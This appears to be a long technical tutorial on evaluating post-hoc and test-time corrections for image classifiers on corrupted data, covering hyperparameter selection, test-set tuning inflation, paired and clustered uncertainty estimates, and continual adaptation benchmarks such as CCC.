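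The table gives the selection rules and the resulting accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5, averaged over three runs. TENT minimises the entropy of the model's predictions. EATA does too, but it skips uncertain and repetitive images and limits how much the important weights change. Without adaptation, accuracy was 18.0%.

| Rule | Which settings it picks | TENT | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | Those with the highest accuracy on clean images after adaptation | 28.0 | 28.9 |
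| Cross-dataset accuracy | The best on another labelled benchmark, here CIFAR-100-C | 31.1 | 14.6 |
| Entropy | Those giving the most confident predictions on the test images | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Consistency | Those giving the most similar predictions for altered copies of a test image | 29.8 | 23.4 |
| Soft neighbourhood density | Those whose features place test images close to others with similar predictions | 28.0 | 19.3 |
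| 100 labels | The best on 100 random test images with labels | 30.3 | 32.3 |
| Median | The middle of the ranking | 28.8 | 18.7 |
| Oracle | The best on all the test labels | 31.4 | 36.0 |

With oracle selection, EATA gains 18 points over the unadapted model and beats TENT by almost five. With settings from CIFAR-100-C, it does worse on average than no adaptation, while TENT loses almost nothing. EATA's extra settings include thresholds for discarding images, and those that suit 100 categories may not suit ImageNet's 1,000. Its results also vary greatly, with a standard deviation of 12.4 points over the three runs. Three runs are too few to show that these settings usually do harm, but such instability is a problem for someone who deploys the model once.

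The failure of the entropy rule is easier to explain. For one image, the entropy of the predicted probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one category, so a model that answers "dog" with complete certainty for every photograph gets a perfect score. TENT and EATA already minimise entropy, so choosing the settings with the lowest entropy tends to select those that have pushed the model furthest towards this kind of collapse.

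Cygert and colleagues found that the consistency rule works fairly well for methods that minimise entropy, and that neighbourhood density does for methods that train for consistency. They recommend these pairings when no labels are available. But they drew the pairings from results on the same five datasets, so those results can't also confirm them. The consistency rule also isn't independent of ImageNet-C, because the altered copies it uses include blur and Gaussian noise, as ImageNet-C does.

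Some methods look better under oracle selection partly because they have more settings to try. Averaged over the five datasets, EATA ranked second and TENT sixth under oracle selection, but TENT ranked above EATA under four of the five rules that use no test labels. AdaContrast, which trains the model to respond similarly to altered copies of an image, stayed first under four of those rules but fell to last under the consistency rule.

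A correction may not help even with its best settings. On DomainNet-126, the unadapted model scored 54.7%, and with oracle selection, only AdaContrast beat it. A developer who included "no correction" among the candidates could have kept the unadapted model.

Methods can also receive information about the test data other than labels. *Test-Time Generalized Category Discovery* (Mishra, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognise known categories in shifted images and sort the remaining images into new categories. In the main comparison, every method is given the number of new categories, which a user wouldn't know. The paper separately reports results with an estimated number.

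### A hundred labels

Choosing EATA's settings with 100 labelled test images gave 32.3% accuracy on ImageNet-C, 3.7 points below the oracle. This was the largest shortfall for any method on the five datasets under this selection rule. The largest shortfall was 7.1 points when settings were chosen by source accuracy and 21.4 points when they were chosen by cross-dataset accuracy.

A hundred images seem too few for this. At an accuracy of 32%, the standard error is

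√(0.32 × 0.68 / 100) ≈ 0.047

or almost five points. But all the candidates are tested on the same images, which makes the differences between them more precise, and the bad candidates are often worse by 20 points or more. The labels are enough to rule out a collapse but not to separate good settings from slightly better ones. On ImageNetV2, where even the oracle improved TENT by only 0.2 points, settings chosen with 100 labels left it a point below the unadapted model.

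The main advantage of the 100 labels is therefore preventing disasters. Across the 30 pairs of a method and a dataset that Cygert and colleagues count, cross-dataset accuracy did better than the 100 labels in 16, worse in 13 and equally well in one.

This way of tuning is practical for a developer who can label some images from where the model will be used. But it doesn't test transfer to an unseen corruption, because using labelled foggy images to choose the settings makes fog a development corruption.

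### Longer streams

Settings can also fail to transfer from a short test to a long one. Cygert and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-R images ten times, so that each model adapted for ten times as long. The table compares accuracy for two combinations of method and rule that had worked well at the normal length.

| Method and dataset | Selection rule | Normal length | Ten times longer | Oracle, ten times longer | No adaptation |
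|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT on CIFAR-100-C | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | 59.6 | 28.7 | 60.4 | 53.6 |
| AdaContrast on ImageNet-R | Neighbourhood density | 39.2 | 7.4 | 36.8 | 36.2 |

TENT could still reach 60.4% on the longer stream, but only with different settings. Choosing the settings by accuracy on clean images found the ones that worked, probably because a model that has collapsed also fails on clean images. This accuracy catches a collapse only if it is measured after the whole stream.

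Rusak and colleagues (2021) likewise found that both entropy minimisation and robust pseudo-labelling collapse after too many passes over the data, and they treat the stopping point as a setting to tune. The validation stream should therefore be at least as long as the stream the developer expects in use, since a setting safe for 1,000 images may not be safe for 10,000.

### When tuning on the test set does little harm

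A large recent experiment seems to contradict all this. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured how much researchers inflate their results by choosing settings on the test data. They used five benchmarks (CIFAR-10, a small artificial dataset called MNIST-1D, and three language tasks) and did 30 runs on each benchmark for each of eight types of model. In every run, they drew new training, validation and test sets from the same pool of examples and trained 30 models, each with a random combination of settings, for a total of 5 × 8 × 30 × 30 = 36,000 models.

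The inflation in one run is

test accuracy of the model that did best on the test set − test accuracy of the model that did best on the validation set

The inflation can't be negative, because no model scores higher on the test set than the one chosen for having the best score there. The table gives the range of average inflation across the eight model types.

| Benchmark | Approximate test examples | Inflation, in points |
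|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 |

In 35 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Rankings hardly changed when the researchers tuned every model on the test set. One pair of neighbouring models swapped places on MRPC and one on CoLA, and the best model stayed the same on all five benchmarks. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that results tuned this way are still comparable with each other, though they don't endorse the practice.

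The conclusion depends on the validation and test data coming from the same distribution. Fregonara and colleagues split a model's accuracy on a finite dataset into two parts. One is its accuracy with unlimited data, A(λ), where λ stands for the settings. The other is the luck of the particular sample, B(λ). With a single distribution, A(λ) is the same for both datasets and cancels out:

validation accuracy − test accuracy = B_val(λ) − B_test(λ)

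Only luck remains, and it shrinks as the datasets grow. This fits the table, where inflation is smallest on the largest test set. If the validation and test corruptions differ, a further term appears:

validation accuracy − test accuracy = [A_val(λ) − A_test(λ)] + [B_val(λ) − B_test(λ)]

The first bracket doesn't shrink with more data. Suppose strong settings give 65% accuracy on noise and 40% on fog, while mild settings give 60% on noise and 50% on fog. A developer who tunes on noise will choose the strong settings, however many noisy images are available, and get 40% on fog. The oracle will choose the mild settings and get 50%, because it uses information about fog that the developer doesn't have.

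The adaptation results show how large this term can be. When Cygert and colleagues chose EATA's settings by accuracy on clean images, it scored 7.1 points lower on ImageNet-C than with the oracle, which chose settings using the test labels. The standard deviation between runs was only 0.1 points for the clean-image choice and 1.0 for the oracle. Using the oracle for every method also changed the rankings. EATA was well ahead of TENT with the oracle but behind it under most of the realistic rules.

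In one check that comes closer to a shift, Fregonara and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks they had already selected on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 newly collected images. They describe the set as coming from the same source distribution, but average accuracy was almost eight points lower than on CIFAR-10. Networks tuned on the CIFAR-10 validation and test sets scored 86.2% and 86.1%. Those tuned directly on CIFAR-10.1 scored 86.6%, and part of that small advantage will be luck. For ordinary networks under a mild shift, the choice of settings apparently matters much less than it does for EATA on severe corruptions.

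They also tuned one model at a time on the test set, leaving its rivals tuned on validation data, and 18 of the 40 models moved up in the ranking. Comparing a corrected model with its base model is unequal in the same way, because the base model has no correction settings to tune. Oracle selection can only raise the corrected model's score. Even without any shift, a reported gain of one point on a few hundred test images could come entirely from oracle selection.

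Unequal tuning can also distort comparisons between corrections. Rusak and colleagues (2021) point out that AdaContrast's developers compared it with TENT at its default settings, without tuning TENT for the new datasets. Giving every correction the same number of candidate settings and the same selection rule prevents this, but it doesn't make oracle selection realistic.

### Tuning at one severity and testing at another

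A correction's best settings can depend on a corruption's strength as well as its type. *Propagate, Then Sharpen* (Bentdal, Blaser and Tai, 2026) tested this on classifiers that label items in a network, such as linked Wikipedia articles. Bentdal and colleagues left the trained classifier unchanged and compared two ways of correcting its outputs. APPNP averages each item's scores with those of its neighbours. Their method, PtS, averages the predicted probabilities instead and makes each item's prediction more decisive after every round of averaging.

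Bentdal and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the numbers describing each item, at five strengths from none to twice the normal spread of each number. At the highest strength, the base classifier's average accuracy over nine networks fell from 67.5% to 42.0%. With settings chosen at that strength, APPNP raised it to 56.3% and PtS to 60.2%, a lead of 3.90 points for PtS. When they chose both methods' settings on clean data and tested at the highest strength, PtS led by 2.28 points.

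About 40% of the advantage therefore disappeared, although only the strength of the noise had changed. PtS was still ahead on average in all 25 combinations of tuning strength and test strength, so the ranking was more stable than the size of the lead. Both figures compare two corrections, so they don't measure how much of the gain over the base classifier survived. A loss that affected both methods equally would cancel out.

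Tuning at the test severity assumes that the developer has labelled examples that are as badly corrupted as those the model will meet. For image corruptions, a developer can instead choose settings at each of the five severities, test each choice at all five, and report the gain over the base model in a 25-cell table, where the tuning and test severities match in the five diagonal cells. If the gain is much smaller in the other 20, a single figure from matched tuning would overstate the benefit to a user who doesn't know in advance how corrupted the images will be.

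## Measuring the gain and its uncertainty

The final test gives one gain for each held-out corruption. Developers usually treat the average of these gains as evidence that the correction works on unseen corruptions. The average can be positive even when the correction makes the model worse on some corruptions. It is also often much less certain than one would expect from the number of test images, because a test with millions of images may contain only ten kinds of corruption.

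### What to report

A developer should report:

- the gain on each corruption, with both models tested on the same images
- the mean and the median of these gains
- the worst result, and the corruption that produced it
- the number of corruptions on which accuracy fell
- the change in accuracy on clean images
- the retained share, which is the mean gain on held-out corruptions divided by the mean gain on development corruptions

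Mintun and colleagues published the error of several training methods on each of the ten corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar, which they chose to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. Subtracting each method's error from the baseline's gives the gains below, in percentage points. The same arithmetic applies to post-hoc corrections.

| Method | Mean | Median | Worst | Corruptions made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
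| AutoAugment | 2.0 | 0.4 | −3.7 | 4 of 10 |
| AugMix | 5.3 | 2.6 | −1.3 | 2 of 10 |
| Patch Gaussian | 1.1 | 0.5 | −2.4 | 3 of 10 |
| ANT | 3.8 | −0.7 | −7.5 | 6 of 10 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 9.4 | 3.4 | −0.5 | 2 of 10 |

ANT has a respectable mean gain but did worse than the baseline on six of the ten corruptions. Its mean is positive because of a 33-point gain on blue-noise sampling and a 15-point gain on single-frequency noise. A user who doesn't know which corruption to expect would also want to see the median.

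Some of the smallest changes may be due to chance. AugMix lost 1.3 points on brown noise and 0.5 on plasma noise, and results on plasma noise varied by about that much between training runs. It's best to report both the total number of losses and the number that are larger than the variation between runs.

A fix for one corruption can do enough harm on others to cancel its benefit. When Hendrycks and Dietterich denoised images before passing them to a ResNet-50, its mean corruption error (mCE) rose from 76.7% to 82.1%. They suggest that denoising removed fine detail from images without noise, which outweighed any improvement on noisy ones.

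The change on clean images is especially important if the developer reports relative mCE, another measure from the same paper. It subtracts each model's clean error from its corrupted error, then divides by the same difference for AlexNet, so it measures how much accuracy a model loses to corruption. A correction that raised clean error and left corrupted error unchanged would lower relative mCE and look like an improvement.

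### Retained share

On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered the average error by 8.9 points and Patch Gaussian by 8.8. Their retained shares on ImageNet-C-bar are

AugMix: 5.3 / 8.9 ≈ 60%
Patch Gaussian: 1.1 / 8.8 ≈ 13%

AugMix keeps more than four times as large a share of its gain as Patch Gaussian does. ImageNet-C isn't strictly a development set here, because AugMix's training excluded the benchmark's 15 corruptions. For a post-hoc correction, the denominator of that share should be the gain on the corruptions the developer used.

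A high retained share can make a method look good even when its development gain was small. AutoAugment has the highest share in the table, at about 65%, but that is only 2.0 of 3.1 points. DeepAugment with AugMix keeps a smaller share (55%) of a much larger gain (17.1 points). The share is also unstable when the development gain is close to zero, and misleading when one set of corruptions leaves more room for improvement than the other. Here the two sets are about equally hard for the baseline.

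### Pairing the two models

Testing both models on the same images makes the gain on each corruption more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas for language models, and they apply equally to image classifiers. Suppose that a correction fixes F of n images and breaks B others. The gain and its standard error are approximately

G = (F − B) / n
SE = √[((F + B)/n − G²) / n]

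Suppose a correction makes a model right on 500 of 10,000 images it had misclassified and wrong on 200 it had classified correctly. The gain is 3 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.26 points if both models are tested on the same images. If the base model's accuracy was 50%, testing the two models on separate sets of 10,000 images would give a standard error of 0.71 points.

The formula assumes independent images, but ImageNet-C uses every photograph many times. Miller describes a similar problem with MGSM, a test of 250 mathematics questions translated into ten languages. Treating all 2,500 items as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points for one model, while grouping the translations of each question gave 1.62. If the results within a group always agree, the group counts as one observation. Miller therefore recommends reporting the number of groups alongside the number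 of questions.

### How mCE reweights the corruptions

An average of the gains gives every corruption equal weight, but mCE doesn't. If A(c) is AlexNet's average error on corruption c, a correction changes mCE by

ΔmCE = −(1/15) × Σ over c of G(c) / A(c)

AlexNet makes the fewest errors on brightness and the most on impulse noise, so a point gained on brightness counts 1.6 times as much as a point gained on impulse noise. Brightness has 9.1% of the total weight and impulse noise has 5.6%, while equal weighting would give each corruption 6.7%.

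A correction can improve average accuracy but worsen mCE. For example, a correction that gains 10 points on impulse noise and loses 7 on brightness raises average accuracy over the 15 corruptions by 0.2 points but makes mCE worse by 0.1.

Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any reference model would work, including one that is always wrong, which would make mCE a plain average of errors. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the plain average beside the mCE and notes that researchers have used slightly different versions of the ImageNet-C task. Reporting both is good practice because readers can compare plain averages without knowing which AlexNet figures each paper used.

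### Matching the base model, data and compute

Two base models can have the same clean accuracy but differ in robustness. The ordinary ResNet-50 in *AugMix* (2019) has a clean error of 23.9% and a mean corruption error (mCE) of 80.6%. Hendrycks and Dietterich's ResNet-50 has the same clean error but an mCE of 76.7%. The AugMix network's mCE of 68.4% is 12.2 points lower than the first and 8.3 points lower than the second. For a post-hoc correction, the right baseline is therefore the exact saved network that the developer corrected.

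Extra training can also account for part of a gain. Hendrycks and Dietterich fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for five epochs (passes through the data) on images with adjusted contrast, and its mCE fell from 76.7% to 74.5%. They compared the fine-tuned network with the original, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training rather than the contrast adjustment. Fine-tuning a second copy for five epochs on unadjusted photographs would separate the two effects. If a correction uses additional images, the control should train on them too, but without the step being tested.

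Using more compute at inference can also improve accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich averaged a network's predictions over ten crops of each image, which improved its accuracy in general but did not noticeably improve its robustness beyond this general gain. A correction that averages several predictions should be compared with a base model that averages the same number.

### Why corruption types are the unit of sampling

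All images with the same corruption share its effect. If a correction happens to suit fog, it will tend to do well on thousands of foggy photographs. Testing it on thousands more will measure its performance on fog more precisely but give little evidence of whether it suits rain. Mintun and colleagues compare the problem to ordinary machine learning, with each corruption as one test example, which would give ImageNet-C a test set of 15.

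Suppose that gains vary between corruptions with standard deviation τ, and that results for individual images vary around their corruption's gain with standard deviation σ. With K corruptions and M images for each, and ignoring the reuse of photographs, the variance of the mean gain is

τ²/K + σ²/(KM)

More images shrink only the second term. The first depends on the number of corruptions, and it soon dominates.

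Economists face the same problem when they survey many people in a few regions. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, explain how to calculate uncertainty for such grouped data. If observations in the same group have a correlation of ρ, ignoring the groups understates the variance by a factor of about

1 + (M − 1)ρ

ImageNet-C-bar has 250,000 images for each corruption (50,000 photographs at five severities). A correlation of only 0.01 between results on different images would make the true variance of the mean about 2,500 times the variance calculated by assuming independence, and the standard error 50 times as large.

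Brain-imaging researchers have made a similar mistake by testing many people on a few pictures or words and generalising to all such pictures or words. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) simulated experiments in which responses varied moderately between stimuli. Allowing for this variation reduced the standardised effect by an average of 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. The usual analysis, which ignores the variation, became more overconfident when participants were added without adding stimuli. Adding photographs without adding corruptions has the same effect when testing a fix to a model.

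Whether to allow for this variation depends on the claim. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) argues that the data alone can't determine this. A developer who claims only that a correction works on the ten tested corruptions can treat those ten as fixed, but has to treat them as a sample if the claim extends to unseen corruptions.

### A worked interval for AugMix

Mintun and colleagues did not publish an interval for the average gain over corruptions, but their error rates are enough for a rough calculation. AugMix's gains over the baseline were:

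| Corruption | Gain |
|---|---|
| Blue-noise sampling | 25.4 |
| Single-frequency noise | 11.6 |
| Concentric sine waves | 8.4 |
| Caustic refraction | 3.6 |
| Checkerboard | 3.3 |
| Perlin noise | 1.9 |
| Inverse sparkles | 0.3 |
| Sparkles | 0.1 |
| Plasma noise | −0.5 |
| Brown noise | −1.3 |

The mean is 5.3 points and the standard deviation is 8.2, so the standard error is 8.2/√10 ≈ 2.6. For ten values, the t-distribution gives a multiplier of 2.26, and the 95% interval is

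5.3 ± 2.26 × 2.6, or about −0.6 to 11.1

The same mean has much narrower intervals for other claims.

| Claim | What could have been different | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix helps on these ten corruptions | The photographs | 4.7 to 5.9 at the widest |
| Training again would give a similar gain on these ten | The training runs | 5.0 to 5.6 |
| AugMix helps on unseen corruptions like these | The corruptions | −0.6 to 11.1 |

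The interval for photographs is deliberately conservative because it treats all 50 versions of a photograph as one observation. The interval for corruptions is still almost ten times as wide. The data leave little doubt that AugMix helps on average on these ten corruptions, but they are compatible with almost no average benefit on other corruptions.

The interval is only approximate, because the ten corruptions are not a random sample. Mintun and colleagues chose them to be unfamiliar, so the average gain on more familiar corruptions could well be larger. There is also no complete list of possible corruptions to sample from.

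The gains are also strongly skewed, while the t-interval assumes they roughly follow a bell curve. Testing more photographs would not correct this. Blue-noise sampling accounts for nearly half of the total gain, and it may be closely related to ImageNet-C's impulse noise. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend recalculating the result with each group (here, each corruption) left out in turn. Without blue-noise sampling, the mean gain falls to 3.0 and the interval becomes −0.3 to 6.4. Leaving out any other corruption gives a mean between 4.6 and 6.0.

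This uncertainty makes the retained share uncertain too. Even if AugMix's 8.9-point gain on ImageNet-C were exact, the interval for its 60% retained share would run from about −6% to 125%.

Comparisons between two methods can be more precise, because both are tested on the same corruptions. AugMix beat Patch Gaussian on nine of the ten corruptions, by 4.2 points on average, with an interval of 0.3 to 8.0. The skew affects this interval too, but the interval is still better evidence for choosing between the methods than their separate intervals against the baseline.

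Narrowing AugMix's interval to two points either side would take about 67 corruptions, if their gains varied as much as these ten.

### Resampling by corruption and by family

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the test results. To apply it to corruptions:

1. Calculate one gain for each corruption, averaged over photographs and severities.
2. Draw as many corruptions as the test contains, allowing repeats.
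3. Average the gains of the corruptions drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Drawing individual images instead would repeat the original mistake. To resample by family, the tester draws whole families in step 2 and averages their mean gains in step 3.

The interval around an average gain can be much wider when families of corruptions, rather than individual corruptions, are treated as the independent units. The *AugMix* paper reports errors on each ImageNet-C corruption relative to AlexNet's, so multiplying them by AlexNet's errors gives the approximate gains. By family, AugMix's average gain was 12.9 points on noise, 10.9 on blur, 9.5 on digital corruptions and 6.9 on weather. Treating the 15 corruptions as independent gives a mean gain of 9.9 and a t-interval of 7.8 to 11.9. Treating the four families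 as the units gives a mean of 10.0 and an interval about twice as wide, from 6.0 to 14.1.

Resampling by corruption gives too narrow an interval if gains within a family tend to rise and fall together. If they don't, resampling by family makes the interval wider than necessary. MacKinnon and colleagues describe a cautious rule of using whichever level gives the larger standard error. The right level also depends on the claim. A tester making a claim about new kinds of blur or noise can keep the four families fixed and resample the corruptions within them, but a claim about entirely new families requires resampling the families.

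Given the overlaps that Laugros and colleagues found between ImageNet-C's four families, a tester may need to merge some of them before resampling.

### What four families can show

Four families are enough to show a large and consistent gain, as the AugMix interval does, but they provide weak evidence about smaller or uneven gains. If a correction had no tendency to help or harm, all four families would still change in the same direction one time in eight (2 × ½⁴ = 12.5%). On a test that uses only the direction of each change, a change in the same direction in all four families therefore doesn't reach the usual 5% threshold. Reaching it takes at least six families, all changing in the same direction (2 × ½⁶ ≈ 3.1%).

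A correction that helps on all four families could still harm up to 53% of families in general, because at that rate four randomly chosen families would all escape harm 5% of the time. If it harmed none of ten families, the limit would be 26%.

The simple bootstrap can understate uncertainty when there are few groups. Compared with the t-interval, its interval is typically about half as wide with four families and about 18% narrower with ten corruptions. MacKinnon and colleagues generally prefer the wild cluster bootstrap, which in its usual form randomly flips the sign of each group's deviations. But four families allow only 2⁴ = 16 combinations of signs, so this method can't make up for having so few families either. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several kinds of interval on simulated tests with grouped questions, and only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave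 reliable intervals. Such a model needs an assumption about how much gains vary between families, and with only four families that assumption can strongly affect the result.

With so few families, the tester should report all four gains and state what unit any interval is based on. A good example is *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026), which studies ways to predict which networks will perform well on corrupted inputs. The researchers resampled 26 sets of networks, and they warn that their intervals ignore the similarities between sets that share a design or training runs. They also say they did not test their predictions by leaving out one type of corruption at a time.

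## Corrections that adapt on the test data itself

A developer who repairs a model by fine-tuning can leave foggy images out of development and then test on them. Test-time adaptation adjusts the model on the test images themselves, though without using their labels, so when those images are foggy, fog is not held out in the ordinary sense.

A tester can still hold out other things, such as the photographs. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) adapted a model on one set of corrupted CIFAR-100 images and tested it on another. When the sets were the same size, the error was within 0.1 points of the error from adapting on the test images, so the adjustments were not specific to individual photographs. The tester can also choose the method's settings on other corruptions and test it on kinds of input stream that were not used to develop it. It is harder to keep the method's design independent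 of the test corruptions, because researchers have developed most of these methods on the same 15.

### Replacing the stored statistics

The simplest form of adaptation updates the mean and variance stored in a network's batch normalization layers. Such a layer turns each signal z into

γ (z − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the signal's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learned in training. An unadapted network uses the stored values of μ and σ, which no longer fit when the images are foggy.

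Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, replaced the stored values with a mixture:

μ = N/(N + n) × μ_train + n/(N + n) × μ_batch
σ² = N/(N + n) × σ²_train + n/(N + n) × σ²_batch

Here n is the number of test images in the batch, and N sets the weight of the training values, as if the batch also contained N training images. With N = 16 and n = 8, the training values get two thirds of the weight. With N = 0, the correction uses only the values from the test batch.

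This lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 71.4% with a single image, 65.0% with batches of eight, and 62.2% with all 50,000 images of each corruption and severity. With N = 0, adaptation outperformed the unadapted model only when the batch had at least about eight images.

The method assumes that the images in a batch share a corruption. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities together, the method reduced the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%, because a mean taken over fog, noise and blur suits none of them. A ResNet-50 with group normalization, which calculates its statistics from each image separately, had an error of 57.3% on the same mixture without adapting.

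New statistics also did little for models trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. One model's mCE fell from 51.7% to 51.6%, while a larger model's rose from 45.7% to 47.3%. Pretraining on such broad data may already have removed much of the mismatch that the method corrects.

### Minimising entropy

TENT, the method of Wang and colleagues, also changes γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. For each batch, it does the following:

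1. Calculate μ and σ from the batch, ignoring the stored values.
2. Predict a category for each image.
3. Calculate the average entropy of the predictions, which is low when the model is confident.
4. Move γ and β one small step in the direction that lowers this entropy.
5. Use the new γ and β on the next batch.

TENT uses a model's confidence as a partial substitute for labels, on the idea that confident predictions on corrupted images are more often right. On ImageNet-C, Wang and colleagues measured an average error of 44.0% with TENT, compared with 49.9% when they updated only the normalization statistics.

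But a model can also lower its entropy by becoming more certain of its mistakes. With a single image, the easiest way to do this is to put all the probability on the category the model already rates most likely. Updating on whole batches makes this harder, but mistakes in one update affect the next, so the model can still gradually collapse into giving every image the same category. TENT can also fail on a hard shift. When a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers, TENT raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

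### Gains and losses in 75 conditions

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested both mechanisms on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. They also tested EATA, which filters the images it learns from. Every method started each condition with a fresh copy of the base model and received 10,000 images in batches of 200. The table gives the unadapted model's average accuracy in per cent and each method's gain over it in percentage points.

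| Severity | Accuracy without adaptation | Gain from new statistics only | Gain from TENT | Gain from EATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.90 | +3.47 | +3.97 | +3.51 |
| 2 | 81.34 | +6.99 | +7.78 | +7.05 |
| 3 | 74.92 | +11.58 | +12.63 | +11.63 |
| 4 | 67.64 | +15.74 | +17.15 | +15.84 |
| 5 | 56.49 | +23.07 | +24.93 | +23.20 |

At severity 5, TENT raised accuracy from 56.49% to 81.42%. Most of that gain came from the new statistics, and TENT's learning step added about two points. Averaged over all severities, TENT raised accuracy by 28 points on noise, 15 on blur, 8 on digital corruptions and 5 on weather.

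TENT did worse than the unadapted model in six of the 75 conditions, and the other two methods did worse in seven each. Most of these conditions were mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the unadapted model was already at least 90% accurate. On the mildest brightness change, TENT lost 1.1 points and new statistics alone lost 0.8.

Such losses are small but could matter for a camera that mostly takes clear pictures. Suppose its images come in long runs, and TENT gains 24.9 points on the severely corrupted runs (its average at severity 5) but loses 1.1 points on the rest. TENT would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 4% of the images were in severely corrupted runs.

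Guha Majumdar and Saha give a 95% interval of 10.3 to 16.3 points for TENT's average gain, treating the 75 conditions as independent. Treating the four families as the independent units widens the interval to about −2 to 30 points, because the gains on noise and weather are so different. The three methods ran on the same images, so the differences between them are more informative than whether their separate intervals overlap. Guha Majumdar and Saha treat the order of the methods as unsettled because of that overlap, but TENT beat new statistics in all four families, by 1.2 points on average, with an interval of 0.2 to 2.1.

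EATA was almost inactive, and its accuracy differed from that of new statistics alone by only 0.09 points on average. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that its filter for unreliable images blocked most updates, but its filter for repetitive images is a more likely cause. That filter skips an image if the cosine similarity between its predicted probabilities and the running average of earlier predictions is above 0.05. If that average is spread evenly over C categories, the similarity can't be lower than 1/√C. This minimum is about 0.03 for ImageNet's 1,000 categories but 0.32 for CIFAR-10's ten, so on CIFAR-10 the filter would reject nearly everything after the first batch.

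A developer who saw only EATA's 12-point average gain would not notice that its main mechanism had stopped working. Reporting both the share of images that contributed to updates and the result for new statistics alone would reveal this.

### Restarts and continuous streams

Resetting the model before each corruption requires a signal that conditions have changed. The standard protocol is now stricter, according to the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026). The model receives all 15 corruptions at severity 5, one after another in a fixed order, with no reset and no signal when the corruption changes.

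The survey and the 75-condition study both cover CIFAR-10-C at severity 5 with similar networks and batches of 200, so comparing their error rates shows what restarts can hide.

| Method | Restarted for each corruption | One continuous stream |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| New statistics only | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| TENT | 18.6 | 20.7 |
| EATA | 20.3 | 17.8 |

The first two rows agree because neither method keeps any information from one batch to the next. TENT loses its advantage over new statistics in the continuous stream, although its settings may also have differed between the two sources. EATA does much better in the survey's results, which suggests that its inactivity came from the settings rather than the method.

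Maharana and colleagues caution that even the continuous protocol is an academic setting. The corruptions always appear in the same order, so methods can come to depend on it, and every image is corrupted at full strength. There are published results for only a few methods on streams where conditions change irregularly, and those results are generally worse.

The protocol is also short. Guha Majumdar and Saha found no collapse in a stream of 256 batches without resets. But Maharana and colleagues report that after ten rounds of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, or 7,500 batches, TENT's error can exceed 50%, which is higher than the model's error without adaptation.

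### RDumb and periodic resets

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a much longer test, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC). Each run has 7.5 million images, or about 117,000 batches of 64. Every image receives two ImageNet-C corruptions, one slowly fading as the other grows. CCC adjusts their strengths to keep an unadapted ResNet-50 at roughly constant accuracy, so harder images alone wouldn't explain a fall in an adapted model's accuracy.

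The paper's own method, RDumb, adapts the model with ETA, an existing form of entropy minimisation, and restores the original model every 1,000 batches. ETA is EATA without the penalty for changing important weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The second column shows results on a shorter stream that joins the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 5.

| Method | 15 corruptions in a row | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
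|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| TENT | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

On the shorter stream, ETA performs better than EATA and is stable, but on the medium version of CCC its accuracy falls to 1.1%. RDumb differs from ETA only by adding a reset, which prevents this collapse and also improves performance on the shorter stream.

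Resetting loses little accuracy because adaptation is fast. On the four extra ImageNet-C corruptions, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 batches, and then slowly declined. Press and colleagues also used these four corruptions to choose the reset interval. Accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 batches, 46.7% with one every 1,000, and 46.4% with one every 2,000. CCC uses corruptions from the same families, so it tests the chosen interval on longer streams but not on unrelated corruptions.

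Results also depend on the base model. With a vision transformer, EATA beat the unadapted model on the shorter stream (44.4% against 40.1%) but lost to it on medium CCC (38.5% against 42.0%), where RDumb reached 50.2%. With a Swin transformer on hard CCC, however, even RDumb scored below the unadapted model (8.0% against 9.3%).

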